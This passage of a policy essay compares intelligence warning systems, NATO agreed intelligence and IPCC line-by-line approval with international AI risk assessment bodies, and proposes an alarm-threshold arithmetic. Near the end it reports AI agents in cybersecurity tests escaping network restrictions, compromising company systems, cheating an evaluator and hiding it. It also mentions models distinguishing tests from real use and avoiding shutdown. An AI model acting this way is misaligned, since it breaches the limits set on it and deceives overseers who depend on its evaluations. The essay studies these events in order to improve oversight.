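The estimate had no apparent effect on policy. Manosevitz attributes this to its unwelcome message, but Treverton and Miles found several causes. Leaders were preparing for war in the Gulf and watching the Soviet Union weaken. Two of the most senior, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, knew Yugoslavia well and may have been reluctant to give up long-held beliefs about it. Somebody quickly leaked the estimate to the *New York Times*. The US ambassador in Belgrade feared that the estimate made the worst seem inevitable and would discourage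 efforts to prevent it.

The estimate also proposed no options for action. One policymaker recalled that it confirmed what he already knew but gave him no course of action "the consequences of which would not be horrible". Van Heuven replied that proposing options was not the estimate's function, and that adding them would probably have destroyed the agreement behind it. Deciding whether to propose options would be harder for an international body, because almost any option for dealing with a frontier model would favour some countries' companies over others.

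Allen's warning came from one official, and the Yugoslav estimate came from all the agencies together. Leaders acted on neither. Both cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often each method fails. But they suggest that neither independence nor unanimity makes up for weak ties to the people who have to act.

### Every analyst or a separate unit

Gentry and Gordon want a small senior unit because they do not believe that ordinary analysts can warn or that their managers would support warning. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, another review of their book, reports that they also favour a hybrid, so they may not want the unit to work entirely alone.

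Patton's experience supports part of Gentry and Gordon's case. He preferred a few specialists to a campaign to educate everyone, which he compared to a campaign against sin, and he found that people given the job became "enthusiasts, if not zealots". He did not think their zeal led to frequent false alarms, because the agencies discussed each warning together before issuing it. Gentry and Gordon would let their unit skip much of that safeguard, so Manosevitz's objection about groupthink and selective evidence is a serious one.

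Proctor found no good evidence that warning needs a rare talent, and he thinks most analysts could learn to consider unlikely dangers. He sees the habits of their offices as the greater obstacle. Some offices reward staff for the number of reports they publish, and an office that has settled on a view finds it hard to question that view. In 1992 an official task force concluded that warning analysts find threats because they set out to find them, which most other analysts do not.

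Jack Davis, a scholar at the CIA's centre for intelligence analysis, takes a third position (Davis 2003). He would leave most warning to regular units, where analysts have the data, contacts and specialist colleagues, but keep a warning officer to issue independent warnings and protect analysts who need to challenge their own office. His main proposal is to involve policy officials at every step, including the choice of topics, methods and indicators. Those officials would then recognise their own reasoning in the warning when the indicators moved.

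This might have helped with Yugoslavia, where policymakers complained that nobody had asked what they needed. But officials could steer the analysis. Davis acknowledges that this happened over Vietnam and Central America, and proposes that leaders tolerate no abuse. The British dossier on Iraq, published the year before his paper, is a reason to want a firmer safeguard.

An international staff could limit the risk by involving governments only at the start. Governments would help choose which dangers to monitor and agree on the indicators before anybody knew which company's system would trigger them. The staff alone would then watch the indicators and decide when to warn. Because the list of indicators was fixed beforehand, the staff would have to report those that had not moved along with those that had, which partly answers Manosevitz's concern about selective evidence. Outside experts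 could have two days to criticize a draft warning, but they could not veto it. The staff would attach any major disagreement to the warning, as the 1975 staff promised to do.

### When an alarm is worth raising

Officials can believe a warning and still do too little. In Davis's reading of the public record, intelligence had warned of the growing danger before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and policymakers believed the warning. They did not take protective measures to match, partly because these would have been expensive and inconvenient and would have provoked opposition. An alarm threshold therefore has to account for the drawbacks of acting as well as the probability of harm.

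The simplest rule compares two expected costs. Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss of L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent it. A government that acts pays C whatever happens. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L.

If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, the threshold is 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent. In the AI example, the cost might be a month's delay to a product, and the loss a serious failure that engineers could use the month to prevent. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the loss prevented (L) falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

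A very unlikely danger can therefore still deserve a response. In 1990, American analysts called full-scale war in Yugoslavia "unlikely". On Britain's present probability scale, which they were not using, that word means a chance more than ten times the 2 per cent threshold.

### Why good alarms are often false

Most alarms about rare dangers will be false even if the staff is good at its job. Suppose that 1 per cent of the situations it examines are dangerous, and that it detects 80 per cent of those and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The results for 10,000 situations would be as follows.

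| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14 per cent, are real. Harmless situations are so common that even a low error rate produces about six false alarms for each real one. But 14 per cent is still seven times the 2 per cent threshold, so a government should act on every alarm.

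Acting only on the staff's alarms would also have the lowest total cost. A government that never acted would lose 50 units in each of 100 dangerous situations, or 5,000 in all, and one that always acted would spend 10,000. A government that acted only on alarms would spend 575 on precautions and lose 1,000 in the 20 dangerous situations the staff missed, for a total of 1,575.

The result depends on the assumption that 1 per cent of situations are dangerous, and nobody knows the true figure for AI. If only one situation in a thousand were dangerous, about 1.6 per cent of the same staff's alarms would be real. That is below the threshold, so governments would be right to ignore them. A staff that cannot estimate how common the danger is should give a range and show how its advice changes across that range.

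### Whether an international staff could survive its false alarms

The arithmetic depends on people responding to the fifth alarm as they did to the first. At these rates, there is a 47 per cent chance that the staff's first five alarms will all be false, if the alarms are independent. Proctor found some writers who hold that leaders forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed attack, and others who hold that repeated alarms dull leaders' reactions. Davis lists the memory of past false warnings among the reasons officials delay. He also cites a senior policymaker who was indignant at analysts who seemed to issue warnings to meet weekly quotas.

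The calculation can include lost trust as an added penalty, K, for each false alarm, which makes the threshold (C + K) ÷ (L + K). If K is 5 units, the threshold rises from 2 to about 11 per cent, and the alarms in the example still meet it, but if K is 10 units, it rises to about 18 per cent and they no longer do. A staff that cares about its reputation therefore has a legitimate reason to wait for better evidence. Because it could also use that reason as an excuse for silence, it should not set K alone or in secret.

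Some correct warnings will look like false alarms because the response to them prevented the harm. In 1961 Britain judged that Iraq was about to invade Kuwait and sent troops, and no invasion followed. Mitzel counts this as a correct warning, but a sceptic could say that Iraq was never going to attack, and nobody can know what would have happened without the troops. If a developer withdrew a model after a warning, it would be just as hard to tell whether the warning was correct, and the developer would probably complain about the lost revenue.

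An international staff is more exposed than the American ones were. The governments it warns would also have different thresholds for acting. A precaution might cost the developer's home country 10 units and other countries 1, which would put the home country's threshold at 20 per cent and theirs at 2 per cent. An alarm with a 14 per cent chance of being real would then justify action in the other countries but not in the home country, which is best able to act. The staff can state the probability and let each government apply its own costs, since no single threshold would suit them all.

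Such a staff could probably survive if most of its alarms were easy to answer. A request to rerun a test might impose a burden of only a tenth of a unit, which would lower the threshold to 0.2 per cent and make a false alarm easy to forgive. The staff could send these requests confidentially and keep public alarms, such as the World Health Organization's declarations of emergency, for the highest level. If every alarm were public and called for a halt to a product, five false ones in a row might well end the staff's funding.

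Before the staff begins work, it should tell governments what share of its alarms it expects to be false. Alarms would be rare, so scoring them would take years, but the staff could score its forecasts about individual indicators every few months. ASPI Strategist suggests testing the Australian centre first in a classified simulation. An international staff could run a similar test in which analysts assess a mix of past AI incidents and harmless cases without knowing which are which.

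## Assessments that many governments must agree on

An international staff that warns on its own authority can be quick, but a government that dislikes the warning can say it never agreed. A multinational consensus assessment removes that excuse because governments agree to it before it is issued. NATO produces some of its intelligence this way, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, approves the summaries of its reports this way.

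### Agreed and non-agreed intelligence in NATO

NATO depends almost entirely on intelligence from its members, which keep many of their secrets from one another. Its "agreed" intelligence consists of texts that the member states have cleared, so they represent the view of the whole alliance. NATO staff also issue "non-agreed" intelligence reports on their own responsibility. The distinction is formal. NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a draft of the alliance's intelligence doctrine, refers to a separate policy document on how to produce agreed intelligence.

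*Trust (in) NATO* (Ballast, 2017) describes how NATO headquarters divided intelligence work before a 2016 reform. A civilian unit and a military unit both drafted non-agreed reports every day. Only the military unit produced the agreed texts, which were a general strategic estimate and the early warnings of the NATO Intelligence Warning System.

NATO's formal warning system was therefore one of the products that needed the members' agreement. It was built to warn of dangers that develop slowly. NATO (2019) calls it the alliance's collaborative means of "long term crisis anticipation" for the North Atlantic Council, the top political body. National representatives meet every year to discuss it. News of a danger that develops within days would probably reach the council sooner through a report that didn't need the members' agreement or from one ally's own intelligence service.

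Countries did not always have a single view. Their civilian and military services sat on separate NATO committees, and a staff member told Ballast that representatives of the same country had openly disagreed several times. At least three headquarters bodies also worked on some aspect of early warning. The reform merged most of this work into one division of about 270 people. Its first head wrote in NATO (2017) that joint production had risen by about a quarter in a year, which is better evidence of the division's speed than of its accuracy. The two committees remained after the merger. According to NATO (2026), they met in Brussels in November 2026, and the secretary general saw intelligence chiefs from all 32 allies.

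The NATO Intelligence Fusion Centre produces only non-agreed intelligence. Gordon, in *Intelligence sharing in NATO*, recounts that the allies could not at first agree on whether to establish the centre, or even on its name, so the United States set it up in 2006 as a sponsored project that other countries could join. By 2010 every ally except Iceland and Luxembourg had sent staff. The centre shares everything it produces with all the members, and Gordon reports high morale among analysts, who have the freedom and time to do serious work. Gordon did not try to measure how good that work is. The centre's history suggests that a group of willing states can start a warning service without waiting for the rest, and that most of the rest may join later.

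A judgement is harder to dismiss as one country's obsession when many governments agree on it. In June 2026 the head of the German army, Christian Freuding, said that Russia might be able to invade a NATO country by 2029. Kyiv Independent's *'It’s NATO-agreed intelligence'* quotes him as saying that this was "not a German timeline" and that all 32 allies accepted it. The Polish and Swedish ministers who warned about Crimea in 2013 could not cite a shared assessment when colleagues attributed their concern to hawkishness.

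But the judgement Freuding cited covers only what Russia might be able to do, not how likely it is to do so. The allies agreed on the threat, but in December 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO shouldn’t wait for consensus to counter Russian attacks* (2026), they failed to agree on how to deter Russia, and some moved their defences forward anyway.

Governments find it especially hard to agree on an estimate when accepting it would oblige them to spend money. In the 1970s the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, argued that many of the Soviet Union's 175 divisions were not ready to fight, and that a few more NATO divisions would therefore make a decisive difference. European governments preferred to count every Soviet division, because a hopeless imbalance justified relying on American nuclear weapons, while a narrow one would have obliged them to pay for more troops.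 Both sides were therefore bargaining over money as well as assessing Soviet strength. Governments assessing AI risks would have the same financial motive, because most of the cost of a precaution would fall on the developer's home country.

### Kabul, Ukraine and Niger

*Heed the warning* (Ikani, 2026) grades warning performance in three crises that NATO members faced: the fall of Kabul in 2021, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the coup in Niger in 2023. Ikani finds that the decisive weakness in all three was that NATO did not reconcile its members' different views into an "operational consensus", meaning enough agreement to act on.

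Ukraine is the easiest case to follow from the public record. American and British officials warned for months that Russia was preparing to invade. French and German officials could see the same troops but were much more doubtful. France's chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that his country's services had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine. British analysts had reasoned similarly about Czechoslovakia in 1968. If the allies had needed to agree on one text in January 2022, they would have had to compromise between a correct warning and a mistaken reassurance.

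In Niger, the allies had different interests as well as different forecasts. France and the United States both had troops there, but after the coup France refused to deal with the new rulers, while the United States kept talking to them in the hope of keeping its base. A better-drafted assessment would not have removed their difference in interests.

Ikani proposes four remedies. NATO should review its performance quickly after each crisis and hold regular exercises in which members practise dealing with divergent views. It should also prepare packages of responses in advance and make more use of red teams, which are analysts assigned to argue against the prevailing view. These remedies are mostly meant to reduce the delay that disagreement causes, rather than the disagreement itself. Prepared responses look the most useful for AI, because governments could agree on them, as they could on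 indicators, before knowing which country's company is involved.

Three cases are too few to show that disagreement is usually the decisive weakness, and anyone studying an alliance of 32 states is likely to find some disagreement before any crisis. Still, the finding is plausible because it matches what happened in the EU before Russia annexed Crimea.

### How the IPCC agrees a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Its unpaid authors assess published work in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. The physical science report of August 2021 followed the IPCC's usual procedure.

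The first is scoping. Governments and observer organisations nominated experts, who met in May 2017 to draft an outline. The governments approved it that September. They have real influence at this stage, since a subject missing from the outline is unlikely to get a chapter.

Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors, and the bureau, an elected group of scientists, chose among them. States compete for influence over the bureau, but they cannot appoint an author directly. Across the three working groups, the bureaus chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees, looking for a mix of regions as well as expertise.

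Review took up much of the next three years. Outside experts commented on the first draft of the 2021 report, and experts and governments commented on the second. The authors had to answer each of the more than 78,000 comments in writing, and separate review editors checked that they had dealt with the comments properly. Governments then sent a last round of comments on the draft summary for policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read instead of the full report.

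The last step is line-by-line approval. Delegates meet with the leading authors for a week or two. The chair puts each sentence of the summary on a screen and asks for objections. Delegates propose changes, and the authors tell them whether the new wording still fits the evidence in the chapters. If an argument goes on too long, the chair sends a smaller group to find a compromise. The authors can refuse a sentence that misstates the science, but they can't stop the delegates from removing a correct one.

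Governments "accept" the full report as a whole, which is a much lighter process than approving the summary. Acceptance means that they consider the report a comprehensive, objective and balanced account but have not negotiated its sentences. The authors may have to adjust a chapter to keep it consistent with the approved summary, but otherwise they decide what the chapters say. A finding that delegates strike from the summary can therefore remain in the full report.

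All this took a little over four years. The software tasks that AI can complete would double in length at least seven times in that period, at the rate the UN panel on AI cites. The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming was faster, taking about two and a half years from the decision to write it, but even that would be long enough for four doublings. An AI body could copy the IPCC's approval meeting, which takes days, but would need a shorter timetable for the work leading up to it.

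### What governments cut in 2014

The best-documented case of dilution is the IPCC summary on limiting climate change that governments approved in Berlin in April 2014.

The draft summary sorted countries into four income groups and included figures of each group's emissions. These showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, were responsible for most of the recent growth. Delegates from several developing countries objected, and the figures were removed. Participants' accounts name Saudi Arabia as prominent among the objectors. The 1992 climate treaty had placed heavier obligations on developed countries than on developing ones. Negotiators were already preparing for the 2015 Paris conference, and a grouping by income could have become an argument for moving some developing countries into the developed category.

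The section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter it was based on, published his letter of complaint to the working group's chairs. He estimated that the delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the text. In his account, nearly every government objected to any sentence that was inconvenient for its negotiating position, and only wording that no government objected to survived.

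Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had worked on the report, thought the objectors had a point about the figures. They argued in *Science* later that year that no way of grouping countries is neutral. A chart by income makes different governments look responsible than a chart of emissions since 1850 would. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who had also worked on the report, wanted the IPCC to get better at categorising countries rather than give up on it.

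The income figures remained in the full report, which runs to more than a thousand pages, and in a technical summary that governments do not approve line by line. But most of the people who need a warning will not see it if it appears only in documents like these.

Delegates mainly cut statements about who was causing warming and how governments should cooperate, and they weakened statements about its dangers far less. This suggests that governments in an AI body might well agree to a general sentence about loss of control but dispute one that identifies where the riskiest systems come from. A warning without that detail may not reach the one government able to act.

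### The scientists' own caution

A text can also understate a risk before any delegate sees it. *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in *Science* by Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, makes this case, using sea level as its main example. The IPCC's report of that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time could not represent it. The widely quoted numbers therefore omitted the part of the problem that scientists understood least and that could do the most harm.

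Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought a drive for consensus tends to produce this result, because experts can agree on what the models show and leave out the processes they disagree about. They accepted that consensus had been valuable in the IPCC's early years, when it established that the basic science was sound, but by 2007 they thought governments also needed to hear about the extremes.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical science group, and several of her co-authors replied that the report had stated the omission plainly and had declined to give an upper limit for that reason. The report did say both things, but a busy official who sees a range ending at 59 centimetres will probably still take that figure for the worst case.

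In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer widened the argument by gathering studies that had compared earlier projections with what later happened. Sea level since 1990 had risen close to the top of the IPCC's projected range, and Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than most models had projected. Brysse and her colleagues proposed that scientists are prone to "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists' professional norms favor restraint and discourage emotion, so they hold dramatic results to a stricter standard than dull ones. Public accusations of alarmism strengthen the habit.

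Their evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A projection can be too low because scientists were timid or because their model was poor, and comparing it with the outcome does not show which. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 matched what followed. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted somewhat too much warming. The bias towards mildness looks strongest in subjects such as ice sheets, which, like loss of control over AI, are poorly understood and have extreme worst outcomes.

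Researchers can partly separate the two sources of dilution by looking at when the change occurred. If a sentence is strong in the authors' final draft but weak in the approved summary, the delegates weakened it. If the draft is already milder than what its authors would say individually, the group's own caution is a likelier cause. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues tried a version of the second comparison for ice sheets. In a study published in 2019, they questioned 22 specialists individually and weighted the answers by how well each person did on test questions. The pooled judgement gave at least a 5 per cent chance that seas would rise more than two metres by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. In 2013, the IPCC's "likely" range for its highest-emissions scenario had ended just below one metre. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the IPCC's definition of "likely" allows up to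 a one in three chance that the outcome falls outside the range. But an official planning a sea wall needs the higher figure, which the 2013 summary did not provide.

The IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers did include the extreme, stating that sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out if emissions are very high. Delegates from 195 governments reviewed and approved that sentence. In this case, at least, earlier reports had left out the extreme because the scientists were not prepared to include it.

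The two kinds of dilution are hard to tell apart, though, because authors know who will read their drafts. An author who expects a delegation to object to a sentence may soften it in advance, and the softer wording will then look like scientific caution.

### What approval adds

Supporters of line-by-line approval answer that it makes governments share ownership of the findings. The IPCC's 1995 report is the classic example. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted any statement that people were changing the climate, and delegates in Madrid spent hours on one adjective before settling on a "discernible" human influence. The word is modest, but once oil exporters had accepted it, other governments could hardly call the finding partisan.

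Approving a report's summary does not bind governments tightly. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the special report on 1.5°C. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. They did not claim that the summary was false. Governments may therefore still neglect a finding even if having approved it keeps them from denying it.

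Supporters also say the process improves the text. Katharine Mach and colleagues tested this in 2016 by comparing drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions. The summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by between 17 and 53 per cent in recent assessments. But text on politically sensitive subjects shrank when governments failed to agree. Only some summaries became easier to read.

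They tracked the changes to one summary through every stage. The summary's authors made most of the changes before the approval meeting, in response to written comments from governments, and these mainly improved clarity and rigour. In the meeting, delegates pushed more for examples and relevance to policy.

This is the best evidence against the idea that approval is mainly a process of deletion, but I have two reservations about it. Mach and some of her colleagues had helped run an IPCC working group, so they knew the process from the inside and had reason to value it. They also measured only length, readability and the purpose of each change, and a summary can become longer and clearer while its most alarming sentence gets weaker. Together, their results and the Berlin episode suggest that approval does little harm to most of a text but a lot of harm to a few passages. That is tolerable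 in a long assessment, but a warning may consist of a single passage, which may be the kind that governments fight over.

### One sentence in three rounds

Suppose a panel of AI experts brings this sentence to an approval meeting: "There is a 40 per cent chance that a developer will lose control of one of its AI agents by the end of next year."

| Stage | Objection | Wording afterwards |
|---|---|---|
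| Round 1 | "Lose control" could mean anything from a brief fault to a permanent escape | There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of next year a developer will be unable to stop one of its AI agents for at least 24 hours after trying to |
| Round 2 | The percentage rests on expert judgement, not on published data | It is unlikely that by the end of next year a developer will be unable to stop one of its AI agents for at least 24 hours after trying to |
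| Round 3 | No evidence supports a particular date | It is possible that in the coming years a developer will be unable to stop one of its AI agents for at least 24 hours after trying to |

The first objection, from a country with no leading developer, improves the sentence by making it describe an event that an outsider could check. This event is narrower, so the authors ask their experts again and lower the estimate from 40 to 30 per cent.

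The second comes from a developer's home government. The authors accept it because 30 per cent does count as "unlikely" on Britain's probability scale, but a minister without the scale to hand will read the sentence as reassurance.

In the third round, another government with a large AI industry objects to the date. The delegates who want to keep the date accept "in the coming years" rather than lose the sentence. The authors correctly object that over several years the chance may be well above 30 per cent, so "unlikely" may be false. The delegates replace it with "possible", so the authors' correction has helped to remove the last indication of how likely the event is.

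Every version could be defended on the evidence, so letting authors reject false statements would not have saved the warning. A better rule would require a delegate who disputes a number or a date to propose another one and give reasons. The body could also borrow from NATO and set a deadline, after which it would issue the experts' own draft as a non-agreed report. Delegates could still withhold their governments' endorsement, but they could no longer keep the 30 per cent figure and the date from everyone else.

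## The AI assessment bodies that already exist

The three main international bodies that assess AI risks do not need governments to approve what they write. A team of scientists under a single chair writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026 and a shorter brief in September. The European Union's panel helps to enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. All three can work much faster than the IPCC, but only the European panel has a legal procedure for sending a warning to an authority that can act on it.

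| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review research on the newest risks of general-purpose AI | Assess the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Advise regulators and alert them to dangerous models |
| Members | One chair and more than 30 writers, with government nominees as advisers | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | 60 experts serving in a personal capacity |
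| Drafting | Writers under the chair | Seven working groups of members | Members, for an alert |
| Approval | The chair | Broad consensus of the members | Majority of all members, for an alert |
| Speed | Yearly, with occasional updates | Yearly, with briefs when members see a need | Alerts at any time |
| Power to warn | Publication | Publication and briefings to the General Assembly | An alert on which the European Commission may investigate |

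### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the report at the first AI Safety Summit, in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles, gave the chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. The countries at the summit each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which was supposed to meet at least twice while the writers worked on a report. The chair decided any point on which the panel could not agree, and a nominee who still disagreed could ask for a footnote or an appendix note. An objection could therefore add to the text, whereas objections in Berlin in 2014 removed most of one section from the IPCC's summary.

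The principles also required the writers to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and be open about contributors' interests. Because the field moves fast, the writers could use good sources that had not been peer-reviewed.

These rules formally covered only the first two editions, an interim report in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the main features for the second annual report. Their advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, and gave "technical feedback only". Outside specialists read the early drafts. Senior scientists, the advisory panel, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then commented on a full draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Developers could correct mistakes about their own systems but had no vote on the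 text.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. A government that disliked a finding could try to dismiss it as British. The best answer is that the writing team, not the secretariat, has full discretion over the content. The United States is also missing from the list of nominating countries, which includes China.

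The second annual report came 13 months after the first, and in between the team published two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards and risk management in November. The chair's authority also makes late changes possible. In December 2024, after the writers had finished the first annual report, OpenAI announced unexpectedly strong test results for its o3 model, and Bengio added a note about them before publication in January. If 30 governments had already approved the text line by line, it would have been much harder to amend.

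But the report remains an assessment. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues noted that models had more often been distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They put this serious finding near the front of a document of more than 150 pages, but did not say which office should respond or by when. The edition does move a little closer to warning by concentrating on emerging risks and including scenarios and forecasts that show how far outcomes could differ.

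Of the three designs, the report most resembles an assessment committee, except that the chair alone makes the final decision. This makes it quick but heavily dependent on the chair's judgement and reputation. Although the chair bears "ultimate responsibility" for the report, its disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any writer, adviser or government. A minister who wants to know who would defend a particular sentence therefore has only that statement of responsibility to go on.

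Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on it. The UN panel drew on the report's synthesis of the risks, and both bodies describe policymakers' predicament as an "evidence dilemma". When the two bodies reach the same conclusion, governments should not count it as two fully independent judgements.

### The UN panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

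According to its *FAQ*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must produce an annual report, and may also write "thematic briefs" on issues of concern and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It covers only non-military AI and may not prescribe policy. The UN calls the panel an "early-warning system", but none of these tasks obliges it to warn anyone. Its job is to analyse existing research, so it will usually learn of a danger after somebody else has published the evidence. The military exclusion also prevents it from assessing some grave dangers, such as the use of AI in nuclear command, though Bengio has said cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists are still within its scope.

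UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of a General Assembly session on 19 June, records the co-chairs' account of how the panel worked. The members formed seven working groups on different subjects, and every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. The whole panel met weekly.

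At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members considered what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would state any refusal at the end. Nobody refused. Bengio stressed that no member could veto the majority's view.

The panel published its report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The IPCC took more than ten times as long to produce its 2021 report, but that report was far longer and went through far more review. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the panel's secretariat, which provides administrative and other support but does not direct the science.

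The July report represents "a broad consensus among its members", which is a looser standard than the sign-off may suggest. A member could sign while doubting several findings, and a reader cannot tell which ones. Ressa told delegates that 40 scientists who must agree will "build toward the center", and told them to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Oppenheimer and his colleagues found much the same caution in climate science, and here it appeared without any government editing the text. A minister should probably read the panel's statements about danger as minimums.

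Governments that cannot vote on a text can still try to influence it. At the June session, India's delegate said risks should not become the panel's sole focus, and Russia's said the text should be politically neutral and cover only non-military uses. France's delegate urged the members not to be afraid of sounding the alarm.

The panel draws its members from as many regions as a multinational consensus assessment would, but it reaches decisions like a large assessment committee. Governments have not endorsed its conclusions, so they can dismiss them more easily than they can dismiss an IPCC summary. The panel accepts this weakness so that it can work faster and be protected from the kind of bargaining that took place in Berlin.

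### Rules, interests and disagreement

The UN's AI panel began work without settled rules of procedure. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions, whereas the UN panel's co-chairs, with up to three vice-chairs, have to write their own. Oweke is not a neutral observer, because developing countries had wanted governments to have more influence over the panel, but his account of the lack of rules is consistent with what other critics found.

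A week after the panel's July report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They said the report should have explained what counts as a consensus and what happens to minority views, and argued that the panel had smoothed over disagreements that its mandate required it to document. At least one of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had supported creating the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

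Ressa had told the General Assembly in June that any member could challenge the wording and that dissent "stays visible". But since nobody used the formal option to refuse, outsiders cannot tell whether the members agreed or decided their objections were too small to justify refusing. At the June session, Britain's delegate asked whether the panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs described their working methods but did not answer that question during the meeting.

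The second complaint is about members' outside interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The panel requires members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. Ressa said that they must keep these disclosures up to date and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. Tucker and colleagues replied, in effect, that the public needs to see the declarations too. They found none for individual members in the July report, which also named its donors without giving amounts or conditions. They said this was not evidence of capture.

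The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Confidential review is therefore a reasonable alternative to full publication. A body whose members may know most of the people they assess probably needs at least a standing committee that can exclude a member from a discussion.

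In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but an interest harms a warning body more when a journalist uncovers it than when a member declares it publicly at the start.

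Tucker and colleagues also found an inconsistency in the panel's report. The panel warns that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems, yet it relies on developers' benchmark scores and on evidence from groups close to them. The panel may have no better figures, but it could mark which ones came from developers and explain how it took that into account.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that when the panel revised the OECD and EU definitions of AI for its July report, it left out the people who design and train the systems. He attributes this omission to an attempt at neutrality. Statements about responsibility were also among the first to be removed in Berlin. The comparison is limited, because nobody has shown that a panel member objected to naming developers, and the report elsewhere calls design and deployment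 decisions the main drivers of harm.

### The September brief

The panel's first thematic brief was also its first attempt to respond to an event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions. They compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a person directing the individual steps.

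This activity had already begun when the panel published its main report on 1 July, but the report's examples of AI systems avoiding shutdown came from laboratories. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The panel released its brief 67 days later, on 21 September.

IST, an American research organisation, has a scale of warning levels for loss of control, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental failure of control. Like Patton, IST distinguishes indicators from actual indications, and it counted the Hugging Face incident as an indication. Under the UN panel's mandate, its members decide case by case when an issue deserves a brief.

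The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the panel's evidence as the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The panel could therefore interpret the incident but had no part in detecting it. If the companies had not disclosed it, the panel might have had nothing to assess.

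The panel's main conclusion was that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can reliably control more capable ones. In the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control. An agent needs a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

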